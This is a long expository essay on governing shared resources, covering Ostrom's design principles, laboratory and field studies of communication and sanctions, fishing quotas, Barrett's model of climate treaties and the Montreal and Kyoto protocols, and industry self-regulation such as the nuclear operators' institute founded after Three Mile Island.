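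Players usually began by working out which total would earn the most. That knowledge alone does not explain the improvement, since when Moir told players the best joint strategy in a 1995 experiment, it affected their choices for only one round. The meetings also let players promise to follow the plan, and the total after each round showed whether everyone had. When it was too high, they could complain without knowing whom to blame. One player announced that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such scolding was often enough to bring the offender back into line.

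If people dislike breaking promises, that can explain both why talk works and where it broke down. Suppose the players agree on the best limit for the group, 4.5 tokens each, which gives each player a surplus of 40.5 per round. A player with 10 tokens who breaks the agreement and puts them all in gets about 76, a gain of 36. A player with 25 tokens does best by putting in 20.25, for a gain of 62. Someone who dislikes breaking his word as much as losing 50 would keep the agreement with 10 tokens and break it with 25. Breaking it would also hurt the others more in the second case, cutting each honest player's surplus to 23, compared with 34 in the first. Ostrom compared the two versions to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and farmers with chainsaws.

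To test fines, the experimenters showed everyone how much each player had put in, identifying players only by number. Players could then pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. They fined each other often, especially when the fee was low compared with the fine, although a purely self-interested player would leave this to others. Most fines fell on the heaviest users, but some people who had been fined struck back at the lightest users, whom they suspected of having fined them. After fees and fines, these groups kept 9 per cent of the surplus, less than the silent groups that could not punish anyone.

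Fines worked much better after a single conversation, and better still when players chose them. The experimenters recalled experienced players and let each group decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups adopted fines, ranging from 10 cents to a dollar, and kept 90 per cent of the surplus after paying for them. The other two groups obtained 56 per cent and broke 42 per cent of their agreements. This gap probably overstates the effect of the fines, because groups whose members already trusted each other may have found it easier to agree on fines, and might have done better than the others even without them.

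Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that other researchers have replicated the basic findings about talk and costly punishment in several kinds of social dilemma. The evidence for punishment is weaker. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment in which returns varied with the total, as they do in the commons game. Letting players fine each other did not increase cooperation or the yield, whether or not they could also talk. Informal agreements were significantly more effective.

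### An outside rule in rural Colombia

Experiments with people who live from shared resources have broadly confirmed the results with students, though Berge and van Laerhoven (2011), in *Governing the Commons for two decades*, note that these participants' responses varied more. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) compared the effects of letting participants talk to each other and of imposing a rule from outside. They recruited 112 people in three rural areas of Colombia and divided them into 14 groups of eight. In each round, every member chose how many months of the year, from 0 to 8, to spend gathering firewood. The more the group gathered, the more soil would wash into its drinking water. The group does best if each member gathers for one month, but self-interested players will each gather for six, which earns them 24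 per cent of the best payoff.

In the opening rounds, without talk or rules, the villagers chose to gather for about 4.4 months on average. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still could not talk, but had a rule against gathering for more than one month. Each player in these five groups had a 1 in 16 chance of inspection in every round, and a player caught breaking the rule lost 100 points for each month over the limit.

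The rule was deliberately weak, because the researchers thought this resembled the enforcement that villagers actually encounter. If everyone else obeys, a second month of gathering earns a player about 43 points and carries an expected fine of 6.25. The chance of inspection would have to exceed four in ten for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. Even so, the rule should have helped, because it lowers the self-interested choice from six months to five and raises the expected payoff at that equilibrium by 73 per cent.

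At first the villagers obeyed the rule more closely than self-interest required. Their average fell below two months in the first round under the rule, but it was back at 4.1 by the last three of the nine rounds. The groups that could talk averaged 3.5 months and stayed near that level. By the end they were earning about 26 per cent more than the groups under the rule. Over all nine rounds the gap was much smaller, 471 points per round against 449, because the groups under the rule had earned well in the early rounds, when they were obeying it.

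Cardenas and colleagues attributed the decline to crowding out, in which an outside incentive weakens the motives that led people to cooperate without it. They measured how far each villager's choice fell short of the one that would have earned him the most, given what the others did. Just before the rule was introduced, the villagers were gathering for 3.5 months less than the amount that would have maximized their own earnings. At the end the difference was 1.7 months, and without one unusual group it was 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Villagers who had been holding back to protect their neighbours' water may have come to see the choice as a gamble on whether they would be inspected.

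The unusual group largely kept to the rule and earned 641 points per round at the end, almost the maximum of 645. The other four groups earned 296, down from 373 before the rule. All five groups had the same inspections and fines but their results were very different, and five groups are too few to show why.

The evidence that the rule did harm is less clear than the evidence that talk worked better. Under the rule, the villagers ended up gathering for about as long as they had before it. They moved closer to self-interest on the researchers' measure mainly because the fines had lowered the self-interested gathering time while their own stayed about the same. Their earnings fell by 37 points per round, but expected fines at that level of gathering come to about 20 points, so fines may account for roughly half the loss. No group continued under the original conditions for comparison, and none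 had both the rule and the chance to discuss it.

Crowding out also appears outside such games. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found that Swiss residents accepted a nuclear waste site in their community about twice as often when nobody offered them compensation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Valencia's farmers also paid fines, but they elected the officials who imposed them, and each fine enforced a promise the farmers had made to one another. The laboratory groups that voted for their own fines were in a similar position.

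### Canals and forests compared

Field comparisons can show whether self-government works outside a two-hour game, although the villages are not assigned at random. In a book published in 1998, the political scientist Wai Fung Lam compared more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers ran many of them with headworks of mud, rock, timber and sticks, while national agencies ran others with modern headworks of concrete and iron. Ostrom reports that the farmers' systems produced significantly higher yields and more crops per year on the same land. Researchers later extended the data to 229 systems, mostly run by farmers, and again found that the farmers' systems tended to be in better repair and to deliver water more effectively.

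Ostrom and Gardner suggested why better engineering could lead to worse results. Floods wash away a dam of mud and sticks, and the farmers near the top of the canal cannot rebuild it alone. They need the labour of those lower down, who will come only if they receive water. A permanent concrete dam removes the need for this rebuilding. If an agency also pays for repairs, the lower farmers can no longer secure water by withholding their labour.

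Part of the difference may come from the systems and their locations rather than from who manages them. Agencies tend to build large systems, which are harder to run whoever is in charge. Farmers are more likely to dig a canal where water is easy to divert and neighbours already cooperate. When their system fails, they may abandon it, so it never enters the data. Researchers can adjust for the size of a system and the slope of the land, but it is much harder to measure whether neighbours cooperated before they dug the canal.

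In 2005 Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom examined 178 groups of forest users. Groups that regularly monitored the forest and punished rule-breakers tended to have forests in better condition, as judged by a forester rather than by the users themselves. The link held whether or not the group was formally organised, depended heavily on the forest or had strong social ties. The study leaves open whether monitoring improved the forests, because a group also has more reason to guard a forest full of good timber than one that has already lost it.

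One study in the Indian Himalayas came closer to separating the effects of management from those of local conditions. The state had been handing forests to village councils there since the 1930s. E. Somanathan, Rajesh Prabhakar and Bhupendra Singh Mehta compared council forests with nearby state forests, using historical and ecological information to make the comparison fair. They reported in 2009 that the councils conserved their forests at least as well, at roughly a tenth of the cost per hectare. This suggests that communities can conserve forests as well as a state forest service for much less money, though it is weaker evidence that they conserve them better.

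### Reviews of the design principles

These studies test self-government or one part of it, but reviewers have tested the whole list of principles by reading other people's case studies and recording which principles were present and whether the commons succeeded. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. Berge and van Laerhoven also concluded that later research had "by and large" confirmed them, but stressed that successful commons only tend to follow the principles and that few follow all of them completely.

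Such reviews inherit the weaknesses of the case studies, including a shortage of groups that broke up early. Finding guards in 90 of 100 surviving commons would not show that guards help if 90 of 100 failed commons had them too. Ostrom included failures such as Mawelle and Bodrum to allow this comparison, and the later reviews also cover failures. But if most of the groups that broke up before anyone studied them also had guards and clear boundaries, the reviews overstate how much the principles help.

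Another weakness is that the person who decides whether a principle was present usually knows whether the case succeeded or failed. This matters little for a principle such as graduated sanctions, because a fine either rose with repeated offences or did not. It matters much more for the requirement that rules fit local conditions, because a reader who knows that the canal silted up can easily conclude that the rules did not fit. Having several people code each case reduces careless errors, but it doesn't remove this bias when all of them have read the same account of success or failure.

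In 2016, Jacopo Baggio and colleagues used 69 cases from irrigation, fishing and forestry to examine which combinations of principles were associated with success. Clear user boundaries mattered more for mobile resources such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for resources that stay in place, such as trees, or are contained, such as water in canals. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions were associated with success in all three settings. The difference between fish and trees makes sense because moving fish are hard to monitor, so the best protection is to limit who may catch them. The finding about local fit deserves more caution, because hindsight is most likely to bias judgments about that principle.

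The number of cases also limits what such an analysis can show. Eight principles, each either present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, so 69 cases leave most combinations untested. Baggio and colleagues also worked from accounts that often left out whether a principle was present, so they developed a measure of reliability to allow for this.

The hardest objection to answer with case studies is that good conditions may produce good institutions. Neighbours who trust each other, have similar incomes and plan to stay, as in Ostrom's long-lived groups, will find it easier to draw up rules, but they might also have looked after the pasture without them. The laboratory results answer part of the objection, because talking raised yields among strangers. The Himalayan comparison answers another part, because it was designed to compare forests with similar conditions. Neither shows what happens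 when someone introduces one of the principles to communities that had not adopted it themselves.

### Trials of community monitoring

Tara Slough and colleagues reported such a test in 2021. Their coordinated trials covered forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda, and water resources in Brazil, China and Costa Rica. They chose 400 communities at random to receive help in setting up regular monitoring and compared them with 347 that received none. Because the choice was random, existing trust or a healthier forest cannot explain the average difference between the groups.

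Most of the 400 communities took up regular monitoring during the year. Across the six countries, monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased users' satisfaction and knowledge, but the researchers described these effects as modest. The trials support the claims that monitoring itself helps and that an outside organisation can start it, but not that monitoring alone can rescue a failing commons.

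The gains were also uncertain in individual countries. In the Peruvian Amazon, researchers gave communities satellite alerts about deforestation and paid local monitors to patrol. They estimated that this reduced forest loss by 8.4 hectares per community in the first year and 3.3 in the second, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out zero effect. In Uganda, monitoring did not change the main index of forest use. Villages with monitors lost more forest outside the monitored areas, probably because some users moved their cutting there.

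Ostrom's defenders can reasonably reply that these trials tested a small part of her theory. In her cases, monitoring enforced rules that users had made, and those who broke them were penalised. An outside programme that trains people to patrol for a year may supply the patrols without the agreement. The laboratory groups that could punish but not talk had no way to agree on rules either, and they also did badly. But if the principles work only together, and only when users develop them over many years, they are much less useful as advice to a government that wants to help a struggling village now. They are also harder to test, since a supporter can blame any failure on whichever principle was missing.

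### Tradable fishing rights

Some resources have recovered or avoided collapse under an alternative to the design principles that leaves fewer decisions to the users. In many fisheries, the government sets a total catch for the year and gives each vessel or company a share it can sell, called an individual transferable quota. These quotas end the race to fish, because a crew with a right to 2 per cent of the catch can take it in calm weather or wait for a better price.

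Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham tested tradable quotas in 2008 using catch records from 1950 to 2003 for more than 11,000 fisheries, 121 of which had such quotas. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below 10 per cent of its earlier maximum. By 2003, fisheries with quotas were about half as likely to be in collapse as the rest. The researchers estimated that if every fishery had adopted quotas in 1970, 9 per cent would have been in collapse by 2003, instead of the actual 27 per cent.

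This is a much larger collection of cases than any review of the design principles has used, and it includes failures that no anthropologist visited. But governments did not hand out quotas at random either, and may have chosen fisheries that were already valuable and well policed. Costello and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing similar fisheries and following the same ones over time, but could not remove it. Their measure also depends on catches, which can fall because fishermen have lost interest in a species or because officials have protected it.

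Selling the shares may also matter less than limiting the total catch. In 2010, Timothy Essington compared North American fisheries with and without such shares and found that the shares mainly made catches steadier from year to year and did not raise the average size of the fish stocks. Quota holders still have Hardin's reason to cheat, so somebody has to count the fish as they come ashore.

Tradable quotas fit some of Ostrom's principles, since they draw a clear boundary around the users and need monitoring and penalties. But they conflict with her approach by letting outsiders buy access. Ostrom found that self-governing groups usually try to admit people who live nearby and would suffer from a bad reputation, and she warned that strangers who pay for a licence may have no long-term interest in the resource. A quota does give its owner a financial interest, since its price depends on future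 catches. However, the first allocation can make a few companies rich and leave deckhands with nothing.

Neither kind of evidence shows that one system is best everywhere, and the two often cover different places. Tradable quotas suit a fleet that lands its catch at a few ports where officials can weigh it. They are much harder to apply to thousands of villagers gathering firewood, who can watch each other more easily than officials could. Quotas also need a government with the power to keep other boats out, and no single country has that power over foreign fleets on the high seas.

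## Global commons and agreements among states

The atmosphere, like the high seas, is beyond the control of any one government. Nearly 200 states share it, and no court can make any of them join a treaty. By contrast, Törbel's villagers could fine a neighbour, and the West Basin's producers had a judge who could bind Hawthorne.

The political scientist Michael McGinnis and Ostrom argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (1996) that findings from villages also apply to global commons, for three reasons. Many local and global problems are alike in substance. Users face the same underlying situation at either scale, so similar principles should help them cooperate. A global regime that undermines cooperation in villages is also unlikely to last.

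The last reason is persuasive, since a forest treaty that led governments to take forests from villages could repeat Nepal's experience after 1957. But it does not show that states can do what villagers did. That claim depends on the two situations being similar, and the same structure can produce very different results as the number of users grows, as it does in the commons game.

### What changes with scale

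*Revisiting the Commons* (1999), by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, says that some lessons from small systems transfer directly to global commons, but that extreme size and complexity raise new problems. It is harder to involve billions of people in making rules, and their cultures differ. Global resources also affect one another, and they are changing faster. States have no majority vote that binds the minority, so a treaty governs only those that accept it. There is also only one planet on which to test rules.

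Villages learned to manage shared resources by trial and error, which is harder to do with only one planet. Suppose ten villages each choose their own fishing rules, and each has a 20 per cent chance of choosing rules that ruin its fishery. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten fisheries collapse is about one in ten million, and the villages that fail can copy the others. A single set of rules for the whole region has a 20 per cent chance of ruining every fishery. Ostrom and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to defend many parallel regimes. It also explains why a global resource such as the atmosphere is so hard to manage, since different rules can't be tested on separate atmospheres.

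Groups can sometimes manage a large shared area well. Mongolia let its herders keep their traditional group property and move long distances between seasonal pastures, while Russia and China imposed collectives with permanent settlements. Ostrom and colleagues reported that about three quarters of the pasture in the Russian part of the region had degraded, compared with more than a third in the Chinese part and a tenth in the Mongolian part. However, the Mongolian herders lived under one government that tolerated their rules, as did the users in most of the successful cases researchers had studied.

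In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), Dietz, Ostrom and Stern added that local institutions have lasted for centuries where communities were stable and protected from outside forces, but that they often fail when change is rapid. Mawelle's fishermen lost control of their beach after a road, an ice factory and party politics arrived. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern thought protection from outside forces was becoming rare, while pollution across borders, tropical deforestation and climate change were creating problems on a larger scale. They recommended layers of institutions that partly duplicate one another, several types of institution, and talks that include scientists, officials and the people affected. They did not conclude that the world needs a central authority.

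### Stern's revised principles

Paul Stern, a social scientist at the US National Research Council, examined Ostrom's design principles one by one in *Design principles for global commons* (2011). He began with six features that her local cases tended to share. The resource covered a limited area, and its users numbered between tens and a few thousand. They used it deliberately and depended on it for much of their living. The people who gained from overuse also suffered from it. Users shared a culture and institutions. They could learn from experience, because the resource recovered within a lifetime and behaved much the same from decade to decade.

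Global commons lack all six of these features. Drivers emit carbon dioxide as a by-product of getting to work and hardly notice it. Much of the harm falls on people on other continents or in later generations. Hardin's herdsman bore a share of the damage he did, but a global company can escape much of it by moving its operations or changing its business. People also cannot learn by making a mistake and correcting it, because carbon dioxide affects the climate for at least a thousand years.

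Stern applied the same analysis to the shared risks of emerging technologies, which he called common-pool hazards. Someone who develops a dangerous technology adds to a risk that other people bear, as Hardin's polluter did, rather than taking from a shared stock. One severe accident may leave nobody a second chance. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a few laboratories may be able to create a particular hazard. A technology can therefore endanger the whole world and still have few enough developers for them to know and watch each other.

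| Ostrom's principle | Stern's version for global resources and technological risks |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Dropped |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly applies |
| Users take part in changing the rules | All interested and affected parties have a meaningful part in making the rules |
| Monitors answer to the users | Monitors are independent and answer to everyone affected |
| Graduated sanctions | Kept |
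| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Kept |
| Right to organise | Higher authorities delegate power and supply knowledge and resources |
| Nested enterprises | Kept |
| *(new)* | Invest in science |
| *(new)* | Combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation |
| *(new)* | Plan for institutions to adapt |
| *(new)* | Use several types of institution |

Stern dropped Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries because nobody can be outside the atmosphere. He was unsure about her principle that rules should fit local conditions, since the planet has too many conditions to list, but he gave an example of how it could apply. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a budget for total emissions over 40 years fits the problem better than a target for the final year. A country that cuts its emissions steadily from 100 units a year to 20 emits about 2,400 units over 40 years. A country that waits until the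 last year to make the same cut emits 3,920, yet both meet a final-year target of 20.

He changed the monitoring principle because large emitters are best placed to measure their emissions but have a reason to underreport them. Valencia's farmers watched each other because every user was also a potential victim. Where users and victims are different people, monitors who answer only to the users may protect them instead of the victims. Monitoring also has to cover the whole world, or companies can move the harmful activity to a place nobody checks.

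Stern's change to the right to organise departs furthest from Ostrom. He warned that a town or company free to make its own rules can shift burdens onto others, so higher authorities may have to limit that freedom in some ways. He also thought that people who want to act need more than permission, because households, for example, are often mistaken about which changes would reduce their emissions most.

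Three of the additions deal with uncertainty. A farmer can see whether a canal is full, but users of a poorly understood resource are tempted to act on the most optimistic forecast, and some of the scientists studying it may have a private interest in the findings. Stern therefore wanted scientists, as well as users and monitors, to be accountable to the wider public.

Stern's list has weaker support than Ostrom's because, as he acknowledged, there are few successful global commons to compare with the failures. He judged six of the eight principles applicable, meaning that they would help if somebody could carry them out, and he listed obstacles to each. In his account, nobody has the power to impose graduated sanctions on a large state.

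Yoder, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *The Promise of Collective Action for Large-Scale Commons Dilemmas*, suggest treating the design principles as one possible set of solutions to three tasks: making people notice the problem, getting enough of them to take part, and keeping them to the rules. Larger-scale institutions could then perform the same tasks by other means. For example, a treaty that cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits of a cleaner atmosphere may be able to exclude them from other benefits.

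### Barrett's treaty model

The economist Scott Barrett developed the main argument against expecting much from agreements among states. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty. States can refuse to join and members can withdraw, so a treaty lasts only if its members do better inside it than outside.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through a simple model from this literature. Suppose that every unit by which any state cuts its emissions brings each state a benefit of 1, and that cutting by *x* units costs a state *x*²/2. A state that considers only itself cuts by 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gained. Members of a coalition also count the benefits to each other, so in a coalition of *k* states each cuts by *k*. Together they cut by *k*², and each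 pays *k*²/2, which leaves each member with

*k*²/2.

If one member leaves, the other *k* − 1 members cut by only *k* − 1 each. The leaver still benefits from those cuts, and its own single unit brings it 1 at a cost of 1/2. Its payoff is therefore

(*k* − 1)² + 1/2.

The states that never joined cut by 1 unit each whether or not a member leaves, so they add the same amount to a member's payoff from staying and from leaving. Staying is at least as good as leaving only if (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) is zero or less, so no coalition larger than three is stable.

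| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 39,601.5 |

A state that leaves a coalition of ten saves 49.5 on its own cuts. It loses 9 because it cuts 9 fewer units, and another 9 because each of the nine remaining members cuts one unit less. The saving grows roughly with the square of the coalition's size, while the losses grow only in proportion to it.

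The coalition of three achieves very little. With 200 states and no treaty, total cuts are 200 units. The coalition raises them to 206, whereas cooperation among all 200 states would raise them to 40,000. The limit of three holds however dangerous climate change is, because a larger benefit from each unit cut raises the gain from staying and the gain from leaving in the same proportion. Two or three states can sustain such a treaty without penalties, which is encouraging for problems caused mostly by two or three states, as may be true of the United States and China with advanced AI.

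The result depends heavily on what the remaining members do when one leaves. In the model, they keep the treaty and make slightly smaller cuts. If they abandoned it, a state that left a coalition of 200 would get 199.5, compared with 20,000 for staying, and a coalition of any size would hold. But the threat is hard to believe, because the other 199 would lose nearly everything the treaty gave them in order to punish one deserter. Barrett's paper also includes a repeated game in which states must be willing to carry out their punishments instead of renegotiating. Treaties in that game also achieve little when many countries share the resource.

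The number three also comes from the assumed costs and benefits. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that for some problems even three countries are too many, while for others 200 is a small number. Suppose that each state can only cut or not cut, and that a cut costs the state 4.5 and brings every state 1. If five states cut together, each gains 0.5. If one leaves, the other four would each pay 4.5 for a benefit of 4, so they stop cutting too, and the state that left loses its gain of 0.5. A coalition of five is therefore stable. If a cut costs 99.5, the stable coalition has 100 members, but each still gains only 0.5. In this version, a large coalition is stable only because its members gain so little that one departure would make cutting not worthwhile for the rest.

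Harstad describes several other changes that allow larger coalitions. Members may impose sanctions on outsiders or pay reluctant states to join, or states may expect that their own departure will lead others to leave. The treaty's length can also matter. Countries that expect to renegotiate soon invest too little in clean technology, because a country that has invested can cut emissions more cheaply and its partners will ask it to cut more. If the members respond to a missing state by signing only a short treaty until it returns, that state also suffers from the lower investment, so it has less reason to stay out.

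### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 contradicts the pessimistic prediction that states will fail to protect a shared resource. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Every member of the United Nations had ratified it by 2009. Its parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

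The protocol required its members to stop buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out could still benefit from a healthier ozone layer, but it lost part of its export market. CFC producers also gained little by moving to a country outside the treaty. Members had reason to enforce the restrictions because they protected their own manufacturers, who had already paid to switch away from CFCs.

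In Barrett's model, a penalty of 31.5 on outsiders would keep ten members in a treaty. Keeping 200 members would take a penalty of about 19,600, almost as much as each gains from the treaty. The Montreal penalties could be far smaller because cheap substitutes for CFCs limited what a country could save by staying out. Each member's cuts in the model also grow as more countries join, whereas a country that has stopped using CFCs has nothing left to cut.

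The United States had a strong reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that acting alone would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The countries were therefore a privileged group in Olson's sense. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and from the early 1990s a fund paid the extra costs of the Montreal Protocol's poorer members. The protocol was also to take effect only once it had at least 11 members accounting for two thirds of world consumption. The West Basin agreement had a similar threshold of 80 per cent of the water rights.

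The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had few of these advantages. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and in the 1990s the alternatives were expensive. A country that banned trade with every outsider that burned coal would have lost most of its own trade. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Only 37 countries committed to cuts. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

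Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each state choose its own pledge and review it regularly. The United States has left it twice, but other states have not followed. Harstad contrasts deep but narrow treaties with broad but shallow ones, and reports the finding that "modesty may pay". To see why in the treaty model, suppose that all 200 states promise to cut by 2 units each instead of 200. A state that breaks its promise gains just 0.5, so mild embarrassment may be enough to deter it. Total cuts would be 400 units, which is more than the 206 that a coalition of three achieves but only 1 per cent of the best total. If the states promised 10 units each, the gain from cheating would rise to 40.5.

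That comparison fits the climate record fairly well. Fossil fuels released about 24 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1997 and more than 37 billion in 2024. Forecasts of warming this century have fallen since the Paris Agreement, but solar panels and batteries have also become much cheaper, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the treaty caused.

The VoxEU column *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters, and argues that emissions would still fall if the talks broke down into two or three competing treaties. In the simple model, 200 identical states divided into separate treaties of three would cut about 600 units, three times as much as with no treaty but far less than the 40,000 they would cut under full cooperation. Real states differ greatly in size, however, and the twenty largest emitters produce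 most of the world's emissions.

### Polycentric governance

In a 2009 World Bank paper, Ostrom argued that a global treaty should not be the only means of reducing emissions. In an interview that year, quoted in the environmental magazine Ensia, she warned that people who wait "until the big guys make a decision" would be in deep trouble. She proposed a polycentric approach, in which cities, firms, regions and national governments all act without waiting for one another.

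The article *The Challenge of Climate Change*, in the Solutions Journal, gives two reasons to doubt that the conventional theory of collective action is a sufficient guide. First, studies of small and medium-sized environmental problems have given weak support to the theory's predictions. Second, burning fossil fuels causes harm at several scales. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, and a city that burns less coal has cleaner air, whatever other countries do.

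The treaty model can include such local benefits. Suppose each unit a state cuts also gives that state alone an extra benefit of 4 from cleaner air. Each state will then cut 5 units on its own, so 200 states will cut 1,000 in total without any treaty, nearly five times what they cut with a coalition of three and no local benefits. But the best total is now 40,800, and the stable coalition still has only three members. Local benefits therefore lead every state to cut more but do not solve the global free-rider problem.

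Critics of the proposal point out that local and global benefits do not always go together. A power station can filter out soot without emitting any less carbon dioxide, and China greatly reduced its smog after 2013, but its coal use later rose to record levels. A response in The Solutions Journal described the organised effort to promote inaction as a special obstacle for climate change. Stern also described how parts of the American coal and oil industries had encouraged opposition to climate science. The users in Ostrom's villages sometimes broke the rules, but they seldom faced an industry-funded campaign to persuade them that the pasture was in good condition. Ostrom herself listed dangers such as leakage, in which emissions move from places with strict rules to places without them.

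Leakage has reduced the gains from regional action. A group of north-eastern American states began to cap emissions from their power stations in 2009. The economists Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2018 that about half of the resulting reduction reappeared as higher emissions in neighbouring states, where power stations generated more electricity to replace what the capped ones no longer produced. The other half was a real reduction, achieved without a global treaty.

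Local organisation seems to help people act. Stern noted that in some studies of American energy conservation, programmes sponsored by community groups or town-owned utilities did better than similar ones run by larger and more distant bodies. But the towns that sponsored them may already have had more willing residents. Reports from city networks have the same problem, since cities that have cut their emissions have more reason to join and publish their figures.

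The best evidence for Ostrom's approach comes from technology. Germany began to pay generous prices for solar power in 2000, and manufacturers, later mostly in China, expanded to meet the demand. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent during the 2010s. No treaty required either country to act, but both lowered the cost of solar power for every other country. In Harstad's models, countries acting alone invest too little in clean technology because part of the benefit goes to others. Countries may well have invested too little over the past quarter-century, but the investment was still large enough to make clean electricity the cheapest choice in many places.

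A region that acts first can also use trade to induce others to act, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did. From 2026 the European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser, and deducts any carbon price already paid abroad. Governments of exporting countries can therefore collect the money themselves by pricing carbon at home, and Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. The charge gives little incentive to a country that burns coal mainly for its own use.

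## Self-regulation among rival firms

Villages and states seldom disappear, but companies can go bankrupt, move a plant abroad or sell it to an owner who feels no duty to keep the old managers' promises. Restraint can also put a firm at a disadvantage. Olson's small producer lost sales to its rivals when it cut output alone, and a firm may also lose sales if it is the only one to pay for extra safety. Even so, some rival firms have controlled one another's conduct for years. American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants, and companies that fix prices monitor each other's sales without help from the courts.

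### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve 18 months earlier, without serious damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew in Pennsylvania.

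The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had other reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for changes, and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed closed until 1985. The companies were also tied financially by the Price-Anderson Act, which requires the owners of all the other reactors to help pay if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, an outspoken critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry reacted so quickly. But the fear of shutdowns probably mattered more, because in 1979 the charge was at most $5 million per reactor, and a utility could lose that much within a year if it had to close one of its own.

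By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and agreed to pay for it themselves. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the US Navy's nuclear fleet, which had an excellent safety record. INPO sends each plant a team of experienced operators, some on loan from other utilities. They watch the staff at work, compare what they see with INPO's standards, and give the plant a numerical grade. They also report to the company's senior managers and check later whether the plant has corrected its faults. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes much of INPO's success to its work with ordinary staff, managers and executives.

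INPO keeps its assessments confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly but prevents people living near a plant from reading them. This is a serious defect by Stern's standard for global commons, under which monitors answer to everyone affected.

Poor grades bring pressure that rises from embarrassment to expense to closure, much like the graduated sanctions in Ostrom's villages. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session every year. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the sources of pressure, and Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. As a last resort, INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the regulator, the NRC, which then made its own inspection and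 in one case ordered a shutdown.

The political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and presents INPO as a powerful force for change. The average American reactor produced less than 60 per cent of its possible output around 1980 and has produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. These gains are hard to credit to INPO alone, because every nuclear utility joined it, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its rules at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements that forced plants and regulators to answer detailed technical criticism. INPO and the NRC also both missed a grave fault at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor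 vessel.

Most utilities in 1979 did not compete for customers. Each sold electricity in its own territory at prices that a state commission set to cover its reasonable costs, so it could spend more on training without losing sales to its neighbour and share a good idea without strengthening a rival.

From the late 1990s, companies selling power in competitive markets took over about half of US reactors. The economist Catherine Hausman reported in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate at these plants and some measures improved. Competition therefore did not undo what the industry had achieved, but these companies had a financial reason to be careful, since a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown. They also took over plants that INPO and the NRC were already inspecting. Hausman's result is therefore weaker evidence on whether competing firms could have built such a system from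 nothing.

### Reputation as a commons

Chemical companies had no law like Price-Anderson to make them pay for each other's accidents, but they shared a reputation. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett, who study business strategy, called this a reputation commons problem. Nobody can stop a careless company from benefiting from the public's trust in its industry, and an accident at that company leaves less trust for the others. The company saves the whole cost of the precaution it skips but bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. According to *Banks' Reputation Commons*, all the firms face sanctions "when one severely violates the expectations of stakeholders."

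This commons exists only because outsiders cannot tell the firms apart. If customers, neighbours and regulators knew how each firm behaved, a careless firm would bear most of the consequences itself. A careful firm may therefore do better to prove its own record than to help improve everyone else's, while a careless firm gains from joining a group that makes it look like the careful ones.

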